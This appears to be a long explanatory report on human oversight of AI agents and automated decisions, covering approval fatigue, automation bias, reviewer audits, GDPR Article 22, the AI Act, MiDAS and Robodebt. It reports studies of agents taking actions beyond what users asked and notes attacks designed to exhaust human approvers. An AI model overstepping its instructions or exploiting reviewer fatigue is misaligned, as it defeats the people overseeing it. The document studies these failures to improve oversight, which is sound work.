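Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the study to support making the automated reviewer the default. In a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

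Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This only weakly supports the experiment's findings, because users weren't randomly assigned to either method and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

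The study measured what people do when an agent interrupts them repeatedly, as many approval steps do. These findings don't show that careful human review is worse than software, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What an approval rate can reveal

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action, and it thinks many users approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove that, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who refuses every harmful command and nothing else will still approve 99.9% of all commands.

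Two reviewers with the same approval rate can differ greatly in how many harmful actions they catch. Suppose each sees 10,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful, and refuses 300. One refuses all 10 harmful commands and 290 that are safe but clumsy. The other refuses 300 at random and will probably stop none of the harmful ones. Both approve 97%, so a company needs to know which actions a reviewer refused as well as how many.

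Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that the same people do engage when a request gives them something to think about. But a developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or takes too long, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans more often. Finding out would require a test with planted dangerous plans.

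A quick approval may also be reasonable if the person intends to check the result later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, watch the agent work and review what it produced, depending on the risk and the time available. Checking later makes sense for an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, but it doesn't justify quickly approving an irreversible command.

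The 97% figure also excludes actions for which people have turned off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control the computer directly, or used a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. These figures show that staff can switch off approvals their company requires, but not how often automatic approval causes harm, because people who have a problem are more likely to report it.

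### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect a reviewer's decision on the first request of the day. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

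Training doesn't remove automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who got unaltered advice.

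That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the affected group's cases came with correct recommendations. If doctors in that group did as well on those cases as the other doctors, they must have scored only about 62% on the cases with wrong recommendations.

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss more than half. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the readers had reason to trust the system before it started making mistakes, much as an accounts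 clerk trusts an agent after a good first month.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) report more encouraging results in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 62.3% of the time without AI help, and 74.6% of the time with a system that listened and made suggestions. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion submitted the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it, though that difference could be due to chance. The cases were unusually hard, and the authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the system.

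These experiments are compatible, because AI advice can help a doctor on average even if the doctor rarely notices when it is wrong. The average matters less for an approval rule, because a company that adds a reviewer wants to know how many of the agent's mistakes that person will stop, and overall results can be good even when that number is low.

### Which mistakes people notice

The catch rate also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task similar to an approval step. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong place in the table. When spotting the error required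 understanding the rules for which emissions count, they caught only 31%.

An accounts clerk would probably show a similar pattern. The clerk can easily see swapped digits in an invoice total if the invoice is displayed beside the payment. An invoice that matches its purchase order but charges for something the contract includes for free will look fine unless the clerk knows the contract.

People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors in Beck's experiment, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Asking people to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones. Companies should therefore be careful about making refusals more work than approvals, for example by requiring reviewers to write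 a paragraph to refuse a payment but letting them approve it with one click.

Software developers have similar trouble with errors that cause no visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general tests that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

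AI can also draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested human review on everyday tasks. People from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action separately stopped 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

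Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described every action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. More than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, so participants saw one every few requests and had much more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one in a thousand.

The results also varied a lot by action. Only 21% of participants allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would be glad of it, so some participants may have allowed it because they thought an assistant should make such calls, not because they weren't paying attention.

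### Are these experiments too pessimistic?

Participants in experiments usually have little at stake, which could make people look worse at review than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Other studies with such experts did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the strongest effects came from online workers who were paid to judge unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

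This is a good reason not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate for a finance manager who checks one payment with the company's money at stake. But expertise doesn't solve the problem, as the doctors in Pakistan and the experienced radiologists show. Real work also brings pressures that a short experiment leaves out, such as a queue of other requests and a colleague waiting for the answer.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

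Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it in the right cases, but Green concluded that people can't do this reliably.

He also objects that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can promise that an official will make the final decision, and this promise takes the place of evidence that the system works. If the algorithm then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved its recommendation.

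In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose method was secret, when sentencing defendants. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score could not determine the sentence. These safeguards depend on judges knowing how much to discount a score when they can't see how it was calculated.

Human oversight could leave people worse off if it persuades an agency to buy a less accurate system. Suppose a benefits agency can choose between an algorithm that gets 1% of cases wrong and a more expensive one that gets 0.2% wrong. If officials catch 15% of the cheaper algorithm's errors, 0.85% of cases will still be wrong, over four times as many as with the more expensive algorithm and no oversight.

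Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Then the public must be able to review this justification, and a democratic process must approve it before the agency adopts the system.

People do sometimes correct algorithms, as Green acknowledges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault, and they were more likely to override it when it was wrong. They could consult the report itself and had experience judging such reports. This suggests that oversight can work when reviewers can form a view without the machine, which a tester reading an unfamiliar command is less able to do.

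A weak check is better than none if the organisation would use the same system either way, but Green is concerned that organisations often wouldn't use it without the check. Institutional review also has gaps. A review before deployment can't catch individual mistakes the system makes later, and elected officials can approve an unfair system that is popular. Companies don't hold public votes on their invoice agents, but they can adopt the requirement for evidence before deployment.

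The strongest part of Green's argument is that whoever relies on a human reviewer should have to show that the reviewer is effective. His objection to overloaded reviewers applies to companies too. In 2025, discussing how Google handles Gmail accounts, he told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

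### How to audit reviewers

A company can measure its own catch rate by planting harmful requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's vendor did. Airport security has long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that it was a test. In an accounts department, software could show a clerk a request to pay a fake supplier, then cancel the payment even if the clerk approves it.

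The company needs enough tests to estimate a clerk's catch rate usefully. If a clerk stops 10 of 20 planted payments, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide a range to show whether this clerk is better than a colleague who stopped 12. But if the clerk stops only 3 of 20, the company can be confident that the clerk's catch rate is lower than that of the attentive clerk in the threshold examples. The tests should include several kinds of mistake, because Beck's participants would have looked excellent if they had been tested only on swapped digits.

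Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert. That biases the measurement if the company later stops testing, but it's an advantage if testing is permanent. The tests must look like ordinary requests, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

Tracking how often reviewers override the agent takes less work, but the rate is easy to misread for the same reason as the 97%. It's more useful for comparing people who handle similar requests. If four clerks each refuse about 2% of payments and a fifth has refused none in six months, someone should look at the fifth clerk's decisions. Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, because a clerk could meet it by refusing harmless payments.

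Response times also have limited value. In Beck's experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. But a very short time can show that a reviewer skipped a check, since nobody can phone Alder Paper and confirm its new bank account in four seconds.

### How extra requests can reduce safety

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to cause it.

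Anthropic's figures can replace the invented catch rates in the threshold formula. If a review still costs $5 and one payment in a thousand is wrong, review is worthwhile for payments above about $29,000 at the early catch rate of 17%. At the later rate of 5%, the threshold rises to $100,000, so reviewing an $80,000 payment is no longer worthwhile.

Now suppose a clerk reviews ten $80,000 payments a day at the 17% rate. This prevents an expected loss of $136 and costs $50. A cautious manager then decides that the clerk must also approve sixty $300 payments every day, and these arrive first. By the time the large payments appear, the clerk's catch rate has fallen to 5%:

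| | Large payments only | Small payments added |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 10 | 70 |
| Catch rate on large payments | 17% | 5% |
| Expected loss prevented on large payments | $136 | $40 |
| Expected loss prevented on small payments | $0 | About $3 |
| Cost of reviews | $50 | $350 |

The stricter rule costs seven times as much and prevents less than a third as much loss. Catch rates for coding commands may not carry over to invoices, and the fall from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of fatigue. But even a small drop in the clerk's catch rate on large payments would outweigh the benefit of reviewing the small ones. If that rate fell only from 17% to 16%, the company would lose $8 of protection on the large payments and gain about $3 on the small ones.

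Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the same problem with 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed this fatigue, so the results don't prove that people behave this way. The 64% isn't a useful target for ordinary work, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were ones a person should see, a far higher share than usual.

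Reviewers don't necessarily catch more harmful actions when they receive fewer requests. When Yan let an AI model handle some of the 18 actions, participants received 10 requests and stopped 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no better than the 59.6% stopped by participants who reviewed all 18. Another group wrote their own rules in advance, which cut the average to 10.9 requests, but they stopped only about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me" as their rule and then approved what the assistant proposed. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a clerk would review a hundredth request. It does suggest that a company shouldn't assume people will review requests more carefully just because there are fewer of them.

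### Giving reviewers a better chance

Rotating reviewers is another way to limit fatigue. European aviation rules normally let airport screeners study X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break from them. A company could pass the queue to another reviewer after 30 requests. Judging by Anthropic's figures, though, rotation might keep a reviewer catching about 17% of harmful actions instead of 5%, which is still poor. Each new reviewer also has to learn what the agent was doing, so rotation works better for checking separate invoices than for overseeing a long project.

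Presenting an agent's work more clearly can save reviewers time without improving their decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old design, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In earlier tests, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the results are a reason not to judge a design by how confident its users feel.

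Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported more promising results in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the coloured ratings.

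The ratings probably helped because the doctors could see which recommendations to doubt and focus on those. An accounts department could do the same by having separate software compare each invoice with delivery records and flag those that don't match. But reviewers may stop checking anything marked green. Three models can all miss the same kind of error, and a fake invoice that closely copies a real one may get a green rating from all of them, so some of the planted tests should be marked green as well.

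## What the law counts as a human decision

Many laws on automated decisions impose more duties on an organisation when a significant decision about a person is "solely" automated than when an employee makes it with a computer's help. Adding a person can therefore take a decision outside the strictest rules, so it matters how much that person has to do. If clicking a button were enough, the testers in Anthropic's study who approved 86% of the dangerous commands would count as human decision-makers.

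These laws protect people, not companies. The invoice agent mostly deals with companies, so the laws cover little of its work, though they might cover a refusal to pay a self-employed plumber. The agent that decides on $200 hardship grants is a better example. Suppose a city council runs it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if three conditions hold:

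- There is a decision about the person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, behaviour or finances).
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The council's agent would meet all three conditions if it assessed an applicant's finances and refused the grant with no official taking part.

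An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The council would probably need a law, because a grant isn't a contract and someone who can't pay the rent is hardly free to refuse consent.

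The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that Article 22, though worded as a "right", is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A company therefore cannot wait for someone to object before complying.

The GDPR doesn't define human involvement. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities wrote that it must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

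### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling arose from a dispute over a credit score. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the loan decisions.

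An employee of the lender made the final decision, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note* (2024) on the case. Companies had generally believed that a final human step like this kept them outside Article 22.

The Court of Justice concluded that producing SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision, because it met all three conditions. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The scoring was clearly automated profiling. The score also affected people significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer whose score was too low.

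The judges also wanted to close a gap in the right to information. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

The bank employee's review did not change SCHUFA's position, because it came after the decision the court was examining. The court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, and did not find that the review was a sham. Its approach makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off at the end.

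The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score to fall under it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores looks much like the banks in the case. One that refuses 60 of them after reading their bank statements probably falls outside it, and cases in between are open to argument. The refusal rate alone can't show whether staff make the decision, just as a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To show that they do, a lender would need evidence of what they consider besides the score.

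It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The court emphasised that the case involved three parties, and much of its reasoning concerned information that one company had and another lacked. If the council's own agent recommends a refusal and an official approves it, the council has all the information. A court might then ask only whether the official's part was a token gesture. An official who follows nearly every recommendation without opening the file would probably fail that test too.

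### A refusal within a minute

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority applied the same reasoning to KSV1870, a credit agency. A consumer had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that KSV1870's score had been decisive and that no human had been involved in the rejection, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

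The authority treated the two companies differently, although both contributed to the refusal. It accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, so an exception covered the check. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so its scoring was unlawful. The authority barred KSV1870 from using this consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the consumer agrees. It also found that neither company had given the consumer enough information.

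The order covers one person's data, though its reasoning would apply to many others. It also leaves the energy supplier free to automate its check but unable to lawfully get the score the check uses unless applicants consent to the scoring.

Even when the law allows a company to automate a decision, the company must still explain it. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to customers who asked questions after software rejected their credit card applications. The authority did not fine the company for automating the rejections.

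### Proposals to change the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that is separate from the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The Commission wanted to replace the wording about a right with a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to establish that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

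Governments resisted the new structure. An early draft from the Council of the EU, where governments negotiate, apparently removed it, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a second draft in April 2026 kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but adopted the Commission's point about contracts.

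That point could matter more than the structure. Under the April draft, a lender wouldn't have to show that a human decision was impossible. An employee can nearly always read a loan application, so if automation counted as necessary only when no human could do the work, it would almost never be necessary. The draft put this clarification in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but isn't itself a rule.

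The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too, and it had none by 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The package was still a proposal in late November, according to Duball in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree.

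### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

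| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Ordinary personal data | Needs a contract, a law or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes |
| Sensitive data | Also needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest |
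| What the person can do | Obtain human intervention, give their side, contest the decision | The same, and the organisation must tell them about the decision |
| Who can say what human involvement means | Courts, with guidance from regulators | Courts and the ICO, but ministers can also make regulations |

Many British companies can now automate a decision without first showing that a contract requires it or that the customer agreed. The safeguards mostly help people who notice a bad decision and challenge it. As an invented example, suppose the council's agent wrongly refuses 100 people. If an official reviewed every refusal before it was issued and caught 60% of the errors, 40 people would still be wrongly refused. If instead only 20 of the 100 complain and the official corrects 90% of their cases, 82 remain wrongly refused, even though the official corrects a larger share of the errors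 reviewed. The people who most need the money may also be the least able to pursue a complaint.

There are reasonable arguments for the permissive approach, but they are strongest for decisions in the person's favour, and the British rules also relax the treatment of refusals. An applicant who is entitled to a grant may prefer an immediate automatic payment to waiting a week for an official. A company that has to involve a person in every decision may hire someone to click "approve", which costs money and helps nobody.

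### The regulator's test of meaningful involvement

British law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says the reviewer should look at the decision while they can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the result. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, and wants organisations to record what the reviewer did.

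Spot checks don't qualify, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Dayos audits a sample of IT tickets every two weeks, which may be a sensible control for password resets, but the council couldn't use the same method to show that humans decide its grants. Designing the software doesn't count either, because the designer acts before the software assesses any particular person. Nor does typing in an applicant's details, because the typist has no say in the result.

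In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement. If the system sent the warning itself and the manager only read about it the next day, the involvement would come too late to count.

The ICO also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the till applies it. But a lettings platform that predicts whether someone will be a good tenant from their payment history and behaviour is making a judgement about that person. The council could therefore argue that "reject anyone who lives outside the city" is a human decision carried out by a computer. That argument would be much harder to make for "reject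 anyone the model considers a poor risk", even though an official wrote that rule too.

These criteria mostly describe the reviewer's position and working method. The experiments on automation bias suggest that an official could meet them all and still miss most of the agent's errors. The ICO's list doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A record that an official spent three minutes on a file and had the power to change the result is good evidence that the involvement was real, but weak evidence that it protected the applicant.

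The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and no final version appears to have followed. Ministers can also override parts of the guidance under Article 22D, which lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this to rule out token reviews or to declare that a light check is enough.

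Police and other law enforcement bodies follow parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which cover only decisions with an adverse effect. They can skip the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision might ruin an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review doesn't depend on a complaint, so it can help a person who never learns what the software did.

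### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits, so the council's agent would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about what the provider must build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the provider has to make it possible for them to:

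- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the deployer must tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Because this duty covers systems that only help, a deployer can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

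For most high-risk systems, neither article requires a person to approve each decision. The council could let its agent decide grant applications automatically while a trained official watches a dashboard and can reverse its decisions. That might satisfy the AI Act, but the official wouldn't be meaningfully involved in each refusal, so the council would still need one of the exceptions in GDPR Article 22.

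Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from CCTV against a database, has a stricter rule. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. Where legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the fields where a wrong match can do the most harm.

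Even people who check separately may make the same mistake, because face recognition software selects people who look alike. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a target among candidates the software had chosen. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Two specialists would therefore be a much stronger check than two ordinary officers, but finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime would be better still.

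The delayed duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws. Orrick attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. A listed system already on the market before the 2027 date must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the Article 14 features. GDPR Article 22 would still apply, so for now it is the more important of the two articles for most decisions about individuals.

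### Decisions reserved for a professional

Some laws avoid arguments about the word "solely" by naming the kind of person who must decide. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, does this for health insurance. An insurer may use AI when it reviews requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers only plans that California regulates, which excludes the self-funded plans of many employers.

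This prohibits automation only for denials. Software can still approve a treatment by itself, because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without care. The council could do the same by letting its agent pay grants automatically but sending every proposed refusal to an official. If the agent proposes to refuse 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, the official could spend ten times as long on each file as they could if they had to read all 10,000.

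However, a licensed professional can sign off a decision without giving it much attention. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). Software had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors over the same two months.

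California's list of what the professional must consider makes such batch denials hard to defend, because a reviewer cannot read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 addresses the problem more directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Both states still need to inspect insurers' records to find out how long the reviews take.

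### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS compared people's claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If someone didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Michigan then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. Someone with an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

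The state ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old cases:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That amounts to about 44,000 wrong findings, including nearly 10,000 in cases where staff had taken some part. The lower error rate in those cases suggests that staff helped, although the cases may have been different to begin with. Even so, almost half of the decisions involving staff were wrong, so some human involvement is little guarantee of accuracy. A rule limited to solely automated decisions might not have covered these cases.

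Years later, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. The claimants mainly complained that the state had taken their money without proper notice or a fair chance to respond. People had a formal right to contest a decision, but it was of little use to those who learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

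### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government removed a human step from a similar process on a larger scale. Its welfare agency had long compared the incomes people reported with their tax records. Staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, a scheme that began in 2015, the agency automated most of this work and was soon starting up to 20,000 cases a week. People had to prove that they didn't owe the agency money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

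The system's central error was to spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system would wrongly record that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, when the person had earned nothing.

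In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

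The debts were unlawful because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, not because they lacked a human decision. Australian law already allowed the agency to use computer programs to make social security decisions, and an employee who approved the same figure would have made an equally invalid demand. A human step would have protected people only if the employee had gone back to looking for payslips.

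## How unclear cases are escalated

A company's invoice agent receives an email from someone who claims to be Alder Paper's auditor. The sender asks it to confirm how much the company owes Alder and to attach a list of recent payments to suppliers. Auditors do send requests like this, but a thief who wants to know whom the company pays might also send one. The company has rules about payments, new suppliers and bank details, but none about requests from auditors.

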